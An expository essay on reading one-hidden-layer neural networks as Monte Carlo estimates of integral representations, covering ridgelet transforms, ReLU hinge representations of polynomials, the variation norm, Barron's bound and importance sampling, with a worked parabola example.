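# Finite-width neural networks as Monte Carlo estimators of integral representations

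## A hidden layer as an average over neurons

A neural network with one hidden layer adds up the outputs of many simple units. Dividing the sum by the number of units gives an average, and the average of a large random sample is close to an integral over the population it was drawn from. Monte Carlo estimation uses this fact to approximate integrals that are hard to compute. A finite network can likewise be read as a random sample of units that approximates an integral over all possible units. This reading gives short proofs of how accurate a wide network can be and of what it looks like before training. It is harder to determine whether the reading also fits a trained network.

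### The network and its parameters

Let the input be a vector x of d real numbers. A hidden unit takes the dot product of x with its input weights w, adds a number b, the bias, and passes the result through a fixed function σ, the activation function. The network multiplies each unit's response by an output weight a and averages over its N units:

f_N(x) = (1/N) Σ a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j), with j running from 1 to N.

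N is the width of the network. A neuron here means one hidden unit together with its output weight, so the d + 2 numbers θ = (a, w, b) describe it completely. The input weights w and the bias b are its hidden parameters, which determine what the unit responds to. The output weight a scales that response and sets the sign with which it enters the network's output.

Many textbooks write the network as a plain sum Σ c_j σ(w_j·x + b_j), without the factor 1/N. For a single network the two forms are equivalent, since setting a_j = N c_j turns one into the other. The choice matters when comparing networks of different widths.

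The examples below use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), as the activation function. With a single input number x, input weight 1 and bias −t, the unit outputs max(0, x − t), which is zero up to the threshold t and then rises with slope 1. Zhao (2026) calls this shape a hinge in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. A sum of hinges is a continuous broken line with a bend at each threshold.

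### Four hinges and a parabola

Suppose the threshold t is uniform on [0,1] and every neuron has output weight 1. For an input x in [0,1], only hinges with t below x respond, and each of them contributes x − t. The average over all thresholds is therefore

∫₀ˣ (x − t) dt = x²/2.

Comparing slopes gives the same result. Each hinge with a threshold below x has slope 1 at x and every other hinge has slope 0, so the slope of the average at x is the share of thresholds below x. For uniform thresholds that share is x, and since the average is zero at x = 0, it equals x²/2.

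Suppose a network has four neurons, with thresholds drawn at 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80. Then f_4 is flat up to 0.10 and has slope 1/4 up to 0.30, 1/2 up to 0.45, 3/4 up to 0.80 and 1 after that. Its five straight pieces roughly approximate a parabola. Another four draws, say 0.25, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.95, give a different broken line.

| x | x²/2 | f_4 with thresholds 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.80 | f_4 with thresholds 0.25, 0.60, 0.70, 0.95 |
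|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.163 | 0.063 |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.350 | 0.175 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.588 | 0.375 |

One network lies above the parabola at all four inputs, and the other lies below it at all four. This happens because each network uses the same four draws at every x. If a network's thresholds happen to fall too far left, its output is too high over a whole range of inputs.

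### The sum as an integral

The averages over four thresholds and over all thresholds are two cases of one formula. A parameter measure μ is a probability distribution over neurons, that is, over values of θ. It defines a function

f_μ(x) = ∫ a σ(w·x + b) dμ(θ),

the average response at x of a neuron with distribution μ. In the example, μ fixes a = 1 and w = 1 and makes −b uniform on [0,1], and f_μ is the parabola. The empirical measure μ_N of a finite network puts mass 1/N on each of the network's own neurons θ_1, …, θ_N. Integrating against μ_N just means averaging over those N neurons, so

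f_N(x) = ∫ a σ(w·x + b) dμ_N(θ).

*A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks* (Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues, 2022) starts from this identity. The width N no longer appears in the formula, so networks with four neurons, four million neurons and a continuum of neurons are all functions f_μ that differ only in μ. *On the Approximation Lower Bound for Neural Nets with Random Weights* (Sonoda, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a slightly different form, in which the measure covers only the hidden parameters and carries the output weights as positive or negative mass. Using a measure also helps because, as the paper points out, a network's output depends linearly on the measure, though nonlinearly on w and b. Mixing two measures half and half therefore gives exactly the average of the two functions.

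### Monte Carlo estimation and its two limit theorems

In *Monte Carlo Methods*, Kennedy (2016) defines a Monte Carlo method as a computation that uses random numbers to estimate some quantity, and notes that the quantity itself is often not random. An integral is the standard example. If U is uniform on [0,1], the expected value of g(U) is the integral of g over [0,1], so the average of g over many independent draws of U estimates that integral. The hinge network does this with g(t) = max(0, x − t), but it uses a single set of draws to estimate a family of integrals, one for each x.

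By the law of large numbers, the average of independent draws X_1, X_2, … from one distribution with a finite mean converges to that mean with probability one. For a network, fix an input x and let X_j be the contribution a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j) of neuron j. If the neurons are independent draws from μ, then f_N(x) converges to f_μ(x) as N grows.

The central limit theorem describes how fast the average converges. If the draws also have a finite standard deviation s, then for large n their average is approximately Gaussian, centred on the true mean, with standard deviation s/√n. About 95% of the time the error is below 2s/√n, and halving the error takes four times as many draws. Sigman (2023), in *The Strong Law of Large Numbers (SLLN) and the Central Limit Theorem*, estimates π by averaging 4√(1 − U²). One run with 1,000 draws gave 3.1622 and one with 10,000 gave 3.1415. Here s is about 0.89,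 so an error near 0.009 is typical with 10,000 draws. The second run's error was about a hundred times smaller by luck.

A rate of 1/√n is slow. Kennedy compares it with Simpson's rule, which evaluates a smooth function at evenly spaced points and has an error of order 1/n⁴ in one dimension. But the rate of such rules gets worse as the dimension rises, while the Monte Carlo rate stays the same as long as the variance is finite. This matters a lot for neural networks because the integral is over the parameters of a neuron, and a neuron that takes a 784-pixel image as input has 786 parameters.

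When the central limit theorem applies to a network at several inputs at once, the limit is a Gaussian process. This is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, which means that every weighted sum of those values is Gaussian. A mean function and a kernel k(x, x'), which gives the covariance between the values at x and x', determine the process. For a network, this covariance is usually not zero because the same neurons produce both values, as the table shows.

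### Dividing by N or by √N

Under the 1/N scaling used so far, a network of independently drawn neurons converges to the fixed function f_μ as its width N grows. All the randomness is in the difference f_N − f_μ, which shrinks like 1/√N. Multiplying this difference by √N keeps it at a constant size and gives the network's fluctuation, √N (f_N − f_μ).

The alternative is to divide the sum by √N. With every output weight equal to 1, the hinge network above would then have an output near √N/2 at x = 1, or about 50 for 10,000 neurons, and this would grow without limit as N increases. If each neuron's output weight is instead set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss, independently of its threshold, positive and negative hinges cancel on average, so the network tends to the zero function under 1/N scaling. Under 1/√N scaling, the variance of its output at x = 1 is the expected value of (1 − t)², which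 is 1/3 for any N. A wide network of this kind therefore stays random, and the central limit theorem describes its approximate distribution.

Neal (1994) brought this second limit into the study of neural networks in the technical report *Priors for Infinite Networks*. Neal showed that random networks with Gaussian output weights tend to a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. He was concerned with Bayesian inference, which requires stating a prior belief about the unknown function before seeing any data. To interpret a distribution over weights as such a belief, one must know which functions it makes likely.

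Later work on training keeps both conventions. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) calls the 1/N scaling "mean field" and stresses that the popular picture of a wide network as nearly linear around its starting weights holds only under a specific scaling of the weights. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) draws the same contrast inside deep networks. With zero-mean random weights and a factor of 1/n, the next layer's values at the start of training go to zero as n grows, by the law of large numbers. With the more usual factor of 1/√n, the values remain random, and analyzing them also requires the central limit theorem.

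There is also a continuum between the two. If the output weights are independent with zero mean, dividing the sum by N^γ gives the output a standard deviation proportional to N^(1/2 − γ). The output of an untrained network therefore goes to zero as N grows for any γ above 1/2, though slowly if γ is close to 1/2. *Normalization effects on shallow neural networks and related asymptotic expansions* (2020) studies such networks during training. For γ above 1/2 and up to 3/4, the output is a limiting function plus a correction of size N^(−(γ − 1/2)), which is the same power of N as before training and would not shrink at γ = 1/2.

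### Three claims about networks and samples

"A network is a Monte Carlo estimate" can mean at least three things, and people often slide from one to another.

Calling a hidden layer an average over neurons can mean that every finite network is an average over its own neurons. This is the identity f_N = f_μ with μ = μ_N, which is trivially true however the weights were chosen and involves no sampling. Sampling neurons from the network's empirical measure can give a different network. For example, suppose we draw four neurons, with replacement, from the empirical measure of the network with thresholds 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80. We recover the original network only if we draw each neuron exactly once, which has probability 4!/4⁴, about 9%. Otherwise, at least one hinge is missing and another counts twice or more.

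It can also mean that, for a given function, some network of randomly drawn neurons approximates it closely. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that n hidden units can reach a squared error of order 1/n for every function satisfying a certain smoothness condition. He explained the idea of the proof as sampling parameters at random from the right distribution. That distribution has to suit the target function, and adding neurons does not correct for a bad choice. If the thresholds in the example were uniform on [0, 1/2] and the output weights stayed at 1, the average at x = 1 would converge to 3/4, but the parabola's value there is 1/2.

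A theorem of this kind also does not cover training. Barron noted that nobody knew whether an algorithm could provably produce accurate estimates for this class of functions in time polynomial in the number of variables. Zhao likewise distinguishes the existence of a good network from the ability of gradient descent, the standard training method, to find it.

The boldest claim is that the neurons of a trained network behave like independent draws from some parameter measure. Before training they usually do, because the starting weights are drawn at random. Gradient descent then moves each neuron based on the error of the whole network, to which all the other neurons contribute. Chen and colleagues, who analyze this situation, state that the ordinary central limit theorem holds for the starting weights but no longer applies once training has begun. This leaves open how far the trained neurons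 are from an independent sample, a question for both mathematics and experiment.

Some experiments look encouraging at first sight. Sonoda and colleagues trained many networks on data from the function sin 2πx and plotted all their neurons together. The points formed a ten-pointed star, as did a distribution they had computed from the function by numerical integration, without training. *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) proves that, in its setting, a trained network converges to a deterministic model as N grows. It also reports that for networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the distribution of the output-layer parameters settles on a fixed shape.

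Both results describe the overall distribution of neurons, so they are weaker evidence for independence than they seem. Evenly spaced thresholds on [0,1] are deterministic, yet their empirical measure also tends to the uniform distribution. Such a grid differs from a random sample in how the neurons are positioned relative to one another and in the size of the error f_N − f_μ at a given width. This error is of order 1/√N for independent draws, but it can be much smaller when the errors of individual neurons offset one another.

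## Integral representations and why a function has many

Sampling neurons requires a distribution over their parameters. Uniform thresholds produce the parabola x²/2, but other target functions need other parameter measures. Mathematicians have several methods for finding these measures, and the methods usually give different measures for the same function. The function a network computes therefore does not determine its neurons' parameters.

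### Two forms of the integral

An integral representation of a function f writes it as an integral of neuron responses. One form is the integral f_μ introduced earlier, with a probability measure μ over whole neurons (a, w, b). The other uses a signed measure ν over the hidden parameters alone:

f(x) = ∫ σ(w·x + b) dν(w, b).

Here ν includes the output weights. For a finite network, ν has a point mass a_j/N, positive or negative, at each (w_j, b_j).

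E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions*, get from μ to ν by averaging out the output weight. They split μ into the distribution π of the hidden parameters and, for each (w, b), the distribution of a given those parameters. The output weight enters the integral only as a factor, so only its conditional mean ā(w, b) matters:

f(x) = ∫ ā(w, b) σ(w·x + b) dπ(w, b).

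The signed measure ν therefore has density ā with respect to π. Averaging the output weights to get ā loses information. If a separate fair coin flip sets each output weight to +1 or −1, then ā is zero everywhere and ν is the zero measure, although no neuron has output weight zero. Likewise, hinges whose output weights are 0 or 2 with equal probability have the same ν as hinges whose output weights are all 1. Both of these populations average to the parabola, but finite samples from them scatter around it by different amounts.

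We can convert ν back to a probability measure whenever its total variation V, the sum of its positive and negative amounts with signs ignored, is finite. *Constructive Universal Approximation by Infinite-Dimensional Neural Networks via Gaussian-Weighted Ridgelet Transform* (Sonoda, Galimberti and colleagues, 2026) describes drawing the hidden parameters with probability proportional to the size of ν and setting the output weight to +V or −V according to the sign of ν.

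### The ridgelet transform

The ridgelet transform produces a signed measure directly from the target function. Murata introduced it for neural networks in 1996, Candès developed closely related constructions in 1998, and Sonoda and Murata extended it in 2017 to unbounded activation functions such as ReLU. *Ghosts in Neural Networks* (Sonoda, Ishikawa and Ikeda, 2021) derives it from the network equation using Fourier analysis.

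Suppose ν has a density γ(w, b). Fourier analysis writes the activation function as a superposition of waves e^{iωz} with amplitudes σ̂(ω). Setting z = w·x + b turns each neuron into a superposition of plane waves in x, whose frequency vectors are ωw for all the values of ω. To match the target at one frequency vector ξ, the network can use any neuron with w = ξ/ω. There is a whole line of such neurons, one for each nonzero ω. The network's Fourier transform at ξ adds up their contributions:

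(2π)^(d−1) ∫ γ̃(ξ/ω, ω) σ̂(ω) |ω|^(−d) dω,

where γ̃(w, ω) = ∫ γ(w, b) e^{iωb} db.

This expression should equal f̂(ξ), the target's own Fourier transform. The simplest way to achieve that is to make γ̃(ξ/ω, ω) a product of f̂(ξ) and a factor that depends only on ω. Write that factor as the complex conjugate of ρ̂(ω), for some real function ρ called a filter. Then f̂(ξ) comes out of the integral, and what remains is a single number,

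(2π)^(d−1) ∫ σ̂(ω) ρ̂(ω)* |ω|^(−d) dω,

where the star marks the complex conjugate. If this number is 1, the filter is admissible and the network reproduces f. Undoing the Fourier transforms gives the density in a plain form:

γ(w, b) = ∫ f(x) ρ(w·x + b) dx.

The ridgelet transform γ(w, b) of f measures how strongly f correlates with the profile ρ laid out along the direction w and shifted by b. The reconstruction formula recovers f(x) by integrating γ(w, b) σ(w·x + b) over all w and b.

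Admissibility imposes only one numerical condition on the filter ρ, so infinitely many filters satisfy it, and different filters generally give different densities. An ordinary Fourier transform leaves no such choice, because only one wave has a given frequency. Sonoda and colleagues tested this non-uniqueness numerically with tanh neurons and a sine wave of period 1 on [−1,1]. Two admissible filters reproduced the target with root-mean-square errors of 0.0006 and 0.0007. Subtracting one density from the other gave a nonzero density over neurons whose output was zero up to an error of 0.001.

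### Lee's construction for polynomials

Lee (2026), in *Explicit integral representations and quantitative bounds for two-layer ReLU networks*, avoids Fourier transforms and works with ReLU from the start. The hinges come from Taylor's theorem. For a twice differentiable function g and t ≥ 0,

g(t) = g(0) + g′(0) t + ∫₀ᵗ (t − s) g″(s) ds.

Replacing t − s by max(0, t − s) changes nothing for s below t and gives zero for s above it, so the integral can run to infinity:

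g(t) = g(0) + g′(0) max(0, t) + ∫₀^∞ max(0, t − s) g″(s) ds.

The remainder term is now an integral of hinges, in which the hinge with threshold s has weight g″(s). For g(t) = t²/2, both g(0) and g′(0) are zero and g″ is 1 everywhere, so the thresholds are evenly weighted, as in the running example. For g(t) = t³/6, the weight at threshold s is s.

With several inputs, a ReLU neuron still responds to one number only, the product v·x for its input weights v. Lee therefore looks for a polynomial g whose values along lines through the origin average to f:

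f(x) = ∫ g((v·x) v) dμ(v),

where the distribution μ of v is spherically symmetric. Lee proves that for any such μ with suitable moments, every polynomial f has exactly one polynomial solution g. Applying the Taylor step along each line then gives hinges max(0, v·x − s). Their weight is 2g_v″(s), where g_v(s) = g(sv). The factor 2 appears because only the half of the directions with v·x > 0 contributes hinges at a given x. Every polynomial in any number of variables therefore has an explicit ReLU representation.

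The solution g can be complicated, and Lee also gives a simpler formula for Gaussian v. It splits f into parts f_k of degree k and replaces each power of a variable in f_k by the corresponding Hermite polynomial, for example x² by x² − 1. Call the result f_k^♯. The weight of the hinge with input weights v and threshold s > 0 is then

2 Σ f_k^♯(v) s^(k−2)/(k−2)!, with k running from 2 up to the degree of f.

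The linear part of f needs only hinges with threshold zero. *Monte Carlo, reproducing kernels and neural networks* (Lee, 2026) gives a short proof using two identities. The average of f_k^♯(v)(v·x)^k/k! over Gaussian v is f_k(x), and integrating hinges in t over their threshold s, with weight s^(k−2)/(k−2)!, gives t^k/k!.

Lee works out three representations of x². Halving them gives x²/2 on the whole real line, built from hinges max(0, vx − s) with s spread evenly over the positive numbers:

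| Distribution of v | Weight of the hinge |
|---|---|
| +1 or −1, equally likely | 2 |
| Standard Gaussian, direct solution | (2/3)v² |
| Standard Gaussian, Hermite version | v² − 1 |

For a fixed v, the hinges integrate to (vx)²/2 when vx is positive and to zero otherwise. Averaging over v gives x²/2 in all three rows. The direct Gaussian solution has no negative weights, while the Hermite version has a negative weight for every v between −1 and 1, a range that contains about 68% of the probability of a standard Gaussian.

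### Where the freedom comes from

The thresholds in this table range evenly over an infinite half-line, so no probability distribution matches them as they stand. A change of measure solves the problem. One can draw neurons from another distribution and divide each output weight by the factor by which the new distribution favours that neuron. In the running example, suppose thresholds have density 2t on [0,1] instead of density 1. Thresholds near 1 then turn up twice as often as before, and thresholds near 0 hardly ever. With output weight 1/(2t), the average is

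∫₀ˣ (x − t) · (1/(2t)) · 2t dt = x²/2.

The new distribution must be able to sample every neuron that contributed under the old one. If thresholds are drawn only from [0, 1/2], no choice of output weights works, because every such network is linear on [1/2, 1]. A change of measure affects the sampling error but not the signed measure ν, because ν depends only on the product of density and output weight.

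Rescaling does change ν. For any c > 0,

a max(0, w·x + b) = (a/c) max(0, cw·x + cb),

so a hinge with w = 1, b = −0.3 and output weight 1 is the same function as one with w = 2, b = −0.6 and output weight 1/2. A population of hinges could have input weights all equal to 1, or spread over any range of positive values, without any effect on the output. Lee suggests normalizing all input weights to length 1 before comparing a representation with a trained network.

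Even after normalization, null measures remain. These are nonzero measures over neurons that integrate to the zero function, and adding one to a representation gives another representation of the same function. For ReLU they start from the identity z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z). It implies that

max(0, x + 1) − max(0, −x − 1) − max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = 1

for every x. A fifth neuron with input weight 0, bias 1 and output weight −1 cancels the constant, and the five together output zero everywhere.

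For infinitely wide networks, the null measures form an infinite-dimensional space. Sonoda and colleagues describe all the null densities in their setting as sums of ridgelet transforms whose filters give 0, instead of 1, in the admissibility condition. They also show that the null part of a density can encode an infinite sequence of other functions without affecting the output. A finite network of N neurons drawn from a null measure with total variation 1 has an output that is approximately zero. The output shrinks like 1/√N, while the total output weight stays at 1.

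For ReLU neurons on the whole of d-dimensional space, restricting input weights to unit length removes most of this freedom. *Tighter Sparse Approximation Bounds for ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) uses a lemma by Ongie and colleagues, which shows that any function with such a representation of finite total variation has exactly one made up of an even measure, a linear term and a constant. An even measure gives a neuron and its mirror image equal mass. The only remaining choice is how to divide mass between mirror images.

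Data, however, occupy a bounded region, where the lemma does not apply. E and Wojtowytsch give the example of x₁² + x₂² on the unit disk. Neurons can represent this function whether they point along the two coordinate axes, along any other pair of perpendicular axes, or evenly in all directions. With thresholds up to 1, these networks agree on the disk but differ outside it.

### Turning the hinges around

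The parabola on [0,1] shows the mirror-image freedom in full. Each hinge satisfies

max(0, x − t) = (x − t) + max(0, t − x),

where max(0, t − x) is a backward hinge, which is active to the left of its threshold. Averaging both sides over uniform t gives

x²/2 = −1/2 + x + the average of max(0, t − x).

At x = 0.25, a quarter of the forward hinges are active, and the average over all forward hinges is 0.031. Three quarters of the backward hinges are active, and the average over all of them is 0.281. Adding the line −1/2 + x, which equals −0.25 at this point, gives 0.031 again.

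The straight line can also be built from neurons. On [0,1], a forward hinge with threshold 0 gives x, and a neuron with input weight 0 and bias 1 gives a constant. One parameter measure for the whole expression therefore picks among three types of neuron with equal probability: a backward hinge with uniform threshold and output weight 3, the forward hinge at 0 with output weight 3, and the constant neuron with output weight −3/2. Samples from this measure look nothing like samples from the original one, but the averages of both converge to the same parabola.

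One can also reverse only some of the hinges, at any chosen thresholds, and adjust the line to compensate. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) show in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* that representations of a function of one input can differ only in this way. Once all hinges have slope 1 or −1, the second derivative f″(t) equals the combined mass of forward and backward hinges at threshold t. For the parabola, this mass has density 1 throughout [0,1], and one can choose only how to divide it between the two directions.

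### The cheapest representation

One way to choose among representations of f is to pick one whose signed measure ν has the smallest total variation. Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, defines the variation norm of f as this smallest value. The definition requires neurons with bounded responses. Otherwise, doubling w and b would halve the output weight a ReLU neuron needs, and repeating this would make the total variation needed to represent f arbitrarily small.

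Savarese and colleagues compute a version of this cost for functions on the real line, with unit-slope hinges and a free constant:

cost = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| ).

If we extend the parabola as a flat line to the left of 0 and as a line of slope 1 to the right of 1, both terms equal 1, which is also the total absolute output weight of the forward hinges. The backward version has a total of 2, half of it from the hinge that supplies x. The forward representation is the only one with the smallest total here, because reversing a hinge adds a negative slope at x = 0, where the parabola is flat, and cancelling that slope takes extra output weight.

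Tilting the parabola to x²/2 − x/2 gives it infinitely many minimal representations. Its slopes at the two ends are −1/2 and 1/2, which sum to 0, so the smallest possible total absolute weight is max(1, 0) = 1. Any arrangement with backward hinges at half of the thresholds and forward hinges at the other half achieves this minimum. The backward hinges could occupy [0, 1/2], or [1/2, 1], or alternate with the forward ones in narrow bands. For smooth functions in higher dimensions, *Nonconvex regularization for sparse neural networks* (2020) also gives an explicit density that is the unique minimizer among even measures, but not necessarily among all measures.

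The variation norm matters in practice because weight decay, a common regularizer that penalizes the sum of squared weights, indirectly minimizes it. For a neuron in a plain sum with input weights w and output weight c, rescaling leaves the product |c||w| unchanged. The penalty (c² + |w|²)/2 is smallest when |c| = |w|, where it equals that product. Savarese and colleagues use this argument to show that penalizing squared weights is equivalent to fixing the input weights at unit length and penalizing the sum of the absolute output weights, as long as the biases are not penalized.

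Some functions have no integral representation with finite total weight. E and Wojtowytsch prove that if a function has such a representation, its kinks must lie on a countable collection of flat pieces, such as lines in the plane. The distance from a circle has a kink along the circle, so no infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer represents it with finite total weight.

### Fixing the hidden parameters in advance

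A simpler method fixes the distribution τ of the hidden parameters before seeing the target and adjusts only the output weights, now a function p(w, b):

f(x) = ∫ p(w, b) σ(w·x + b) dτ(w, b).

Bach measures the size of f by the smallest possible value of ∫ p² dτ, whose square root is a norm. The functions for which it is finite form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a function space that a kernel determines completely. Its kernel is

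k(x, x′) = ∫ σ(w·x + b) σ(w·x′ + b) dτ(w, b).

The average of |p| never exceeds the square root of the average of p². Every function in the kernel space therefore has a finite variation norm no larger than its kernel norm. *On Sparsity in Overparametrised Shallow ReLU Networks* (2020) notes that this inclusion holds for any base distribution.

The reverse inclusion fails even for a single neuron. With forward hinges and uniform thresholds on [0,1], p is f″, so the squared kernel norm is ∫ f″² and the variation norm is ∫ |f″|. Both equal 1 for the parabola. A density can only approximate a single hinge with threshold 1/2, for instance by putting output weight 1/ε on all thresholds in an interval of width ε around 1/2. The total output weight is 1 for every ε, but ∫ p² is 1/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. The hinge has variation norm 1 but lies outside the kernel space.

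This difference matters when the target depends on only a few directions in its input. With the variation norm, Bach's bound on the excess prediction error after n observations falls roughly like n^(−1/(d+3)) for a general target with d inputs. If the target depends on only s directions, the bound falls roughly like n^(−1/(s+3)), even if those directions are unknown beforehand. For d = 100 and s = 2, the exponent improves from −1/103 to −1/5. Kernel methods cannot adapt in this way because their hidden parameters cannot concentrate on the relevant directions, but they are much easier to compute. Bach found no polynomial-time algorithm that keeps the better rate and left open whether one exists.

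### Singling out one representation

A function alone does not determine which distribution a network's neurons came from. Identifying the distribution requires a rule that selects one representation, and different rules give different distributions.

Weight decay favours the representation with the smallest total variation, which is unique for x²/2 but not for its tilted version. With finite data, even the function may not be unique. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units to fit ten points with slight weight decay. Both reached the minimum total variation of 4.35 but computed different functions. Bach shows that for n data points, some fit with the smallest total variation uses at most n neurons. Independent draws from such a measure would repeat those neurons instead of sampling a smooth population.

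A quadratic penalty on the density γ behaves differently, because spreading output weight over many neurons reduces the sum of squares. In an idealized setting, *Ridge Regression with Over-Parametrized Two-Layer Networks Converge to Ridgelet Spectrum* (2020) shows that this penalty gives a unique minimizer, which is a form of the ridgelet transform. Sonoda, Ishikawa and Ikeda also obtain a unique minimum-norm solution, but the filter that produces it depends on both the norm and the activation function.

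Without a penalty, the starting weights and the path of training determine the measure. E and Wojtowytsch point out that initialization usually makes (a, w, b) and (−a, w, b) equally likely. An infinitely wide network then starts with an output of zero, although its neurons have substantial weights. The training error depends only on the function, so removing a part of the measure that has no effect on the output does not directly lower the error. Lee saw signs of the Hermite version in a network trained on x², which had some small negative output weights, but noted that the initialization could also explain them.

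Sonoda (2020), in *Fast Approximation and Estimation Bounds of Kernel Quadrature for Infinitely Wide Models*, proposes treating two measures as the same whenever they give the same function. That makes sense if only the limiting function matters, but it is too coarse for deciding whether neurons behave like a random sample, because measures that give the same function can produce finite networks with very different errors.

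## The law of large numbers and the number of neurons needed

When a network's neurons are independent draws from a parameter measure, a short identity gives its average error exactly. This error depends on the width N and on how large the neurons are compared with the function they average to. Barron's theorem and most later bounds of this kind follow from this identity.

### The error of N independent neurons

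Fix a distribution of inputs and let ‖g‖² be the average of g(x)² over it. The square root ‖g‖, the L² norm, measures the size of a function g. Let φ_1, …, φ_N be independent draws of a random function φ whose mean at every x is f(x). For a network, φ_j(x) = a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j), and the error at x is

f_N(x) − f(x) = (1/N) Σ (φ_j(x) − f(x)).

Squaring this sum produces N² products. A product of two different neurons' deviations has expected value zero, because the deviations are independent and each has mean zero. Only the N squares remain, each with expected value E φ(x)² − f(x)². Dividing by N² and averaging over the inputs gives

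E‖f_N − f‖² = (1/N)(E‖φ‖² − ‖f‖²).

This identity holds exactly for every N, including N = 1. Chen and colleagues also state it and point out that the input dimension affects it only through E‖φ‖², the mean squared size of a neuron.

In the running example, let x be uniform on [0,1]. A hinge with threshold t has ‖φ‖² = (1 − t)³/3, which averages to 1/12 over uniform thresholds. The parabola x²/2 has ‖f‖² = 1/20. The difference is 1/30, so the expected squared error is 1/(30N). A root-mean-square error of 0.01 requires about 333 neurons, and 0.001 requires about 33,000.

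For N = 4 the formula gives an average squared error of 0.0083. The two four-neuron networks tabulated earlier have squared errors of 0.0025 and 0.0060, so both are better than average. A few very bad draws raise the average. For instance, four thresholds close to 0 give a squared error near 0.133.

### Some draw is at least as good as the average

The errors of all possible draws cannot all lie above their own average. For every N there is therefore at least one network of N neurons with

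‖f_N − f‖² ≤ (1/N)(E‖φ‖² − ‖f‖²).

The general form of this step is Maurey's lemma, a deterministic result named after the mathematician Bernard Maurey. Suppose f is an average of functions whose L² norms are all at most b. Then for every N, we can choose N of those functions, with repeats allowed, so that the squared L² distance between their average and f is at most (b² − ‖f‖²)/N.

Good networks are also easy to find by sampling from the right distribution, although finding such a distribution for a given f is hard. A nonnegative random quantity exceeds twice its mean with probability at most one half, so the chance that ten independently sampled networks all have more than twice the expected squared error is below one in a thousand.

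### Barron's theorem

Barron's 1993 theorem finds such a distribution from the target's Fourier transform. It has four premises:

- The inputs lie in a ball of radius r around the origin, with any probability distribution on it.
- On this ball, f is a superposition of waves, f(x) = ∫ e^{iω·x} F(ω) dω.
- The constant C_f = ∫ |ω| |F(ω)| dω is finite, so high frequencies have little weight.
- The activation function is sigmoidal, meaning that it is bounded and goes from 0 far to the left to 1 far to the right.

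Then for every N there is a network of N neurons plus a constant whose squared error is at most (2rC_f)²/N.

The proof turns waves into steps. Writing θ(ω) for the phase of F(ω), we have for a real function f

f(x) − f(0) = ∫ [cos(ω·x + θ(ω)) − cos θ(ω)] |F(ω)| dω.

For a given ω, the expression in brackets is a wave that varies only along the direction of ω. The position z along this direction lies between −r and r. The wave is zero at z = 0 and has a slope of at most |ω|. Since a function of one variable is the integral of its slope, the wave is a mixture of steps, each weighted by the slope at its position. The total absolute weight is at most 2r|ω| for one frequency and therefore at most 2rC_f for all frequencies together.

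We draw a step with probability proportional to its absolute weight and give it output weight V or −V, matching the sign of its original weight, where V is the total absolute weight. No step exceeds 1, so E‖φ‖² is at most V², and the existence argument gives the bound. A sigmoidal neuron with very large input weights is close to a step, so the result carries over to sigmoidal networks.

The same argument works for hinges, but the weights then come from the second derivative of the wave, which can be as large as |ω|². The argument therefore requires ∫ |ω|² |F(ω)| dω to be finite, which is a stronger condition.

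### The best sampling density

The change of measure introduced earlier, also known as importance sampling, changes E‖φ‖², so the number of neurons needed depends on the sampling density. We can write the target as f = ∫ ψ_z dz, where z stands for the hidden parameters and ψ_z is the contribution of the neurons at z. In the example, z is the threshold t, and ψ_t(x) = max(0, x − t). If we draw z with density p, the neuron becomes ψ_z/p(z), and the factor 1/p(z) in its output weight is an importance weight.

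The mean squared size of a neuron is now ∫ ‖ψ_z‖²/p(z) dz. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(∫ ‖ψ_z‖ dz)² ≤ ∫ ‖ψ_z‖²/p(z) dz,

with equality exactly when p(z) is proportional to ‖ψ_z‖. The best density therefore samples each neuron in proportion to the L² size of its contribution, and the expected squared error becomes

(1/N)[(∫ ‖ψ_z‖ dz)² − ‖f‖²].

Lee proves this as a variation on the classical result about importance sampling for integrals.

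For the hinges, ‖ψ_t‖ is proportional to (1 − t)^(3/2), so the best density is (5/2)(1 − t)^(3/2). Half of the thresholds now fall below 0.24. This makes sense because a hinge with a small threshold affects most of the interval, while one with threshold 0.9 affects only the last tenth. The output weight is (2/5)(1 − t)^(−3/2), which is 0.4 at t = 0 and about 12.6 at t = 0.9. The mean squared size of a neuron falls from 1/12 to 4/75, and

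4/75 − 1/20 = 1/300.

The expected squared error is 1/(300N), so ten times fewer neurons do the same job as with uniform thresholds.

Other choices can be much worse:

| How the neurons are sampled | N × expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Forward hinges, best density (5/2)(1 − t)^(3/2) | 0.0033 |
| Forward hinges, density 2(1 − t) | 0.0056 |
| Forward hinges, uniform density | 0.033 |
| Forward hinges, density 2t | infinite |
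| Backward hinges plus a line, best density | 1.66 |
| Backward hinges plus a line, three types equally likely | 1.95 |

Sampling from the density 2t, the earlier example of a change of measure, occasionally produces a threshold near 0 with a very large output weight, which makes the variance infinite. The mean is finite, so the law of large numbers still applies and the error goes to zero, but the identity gives no rate.

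The last two rows use the representation of the parabola as −1/2 + x plus the average of backward hinges. This representation needs about 500 times as many neurons as the forward one, even when both use their best densities. The constant and the line are much larger than the parabola and largely cancel each other, and a random sample reproduces this cancellation only roughly. Importance sampling cannot fix this, so one would have to put the line into the network exactly or choose another representation.

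Under the best density, every neuron has the same L² norm once its output weight is included. In the example this norm is 0.231, barely above the parabola's norm of 0.224. Lee suggests that trained networks might share this property, and found neurons with similar norms in networks trained on two polynomial targets. This is weak evidence for the sampled-neuron view, because Lee did not mean the experiments to be conclusive. Equal norms are also not evidence for or against the neurons being independent.

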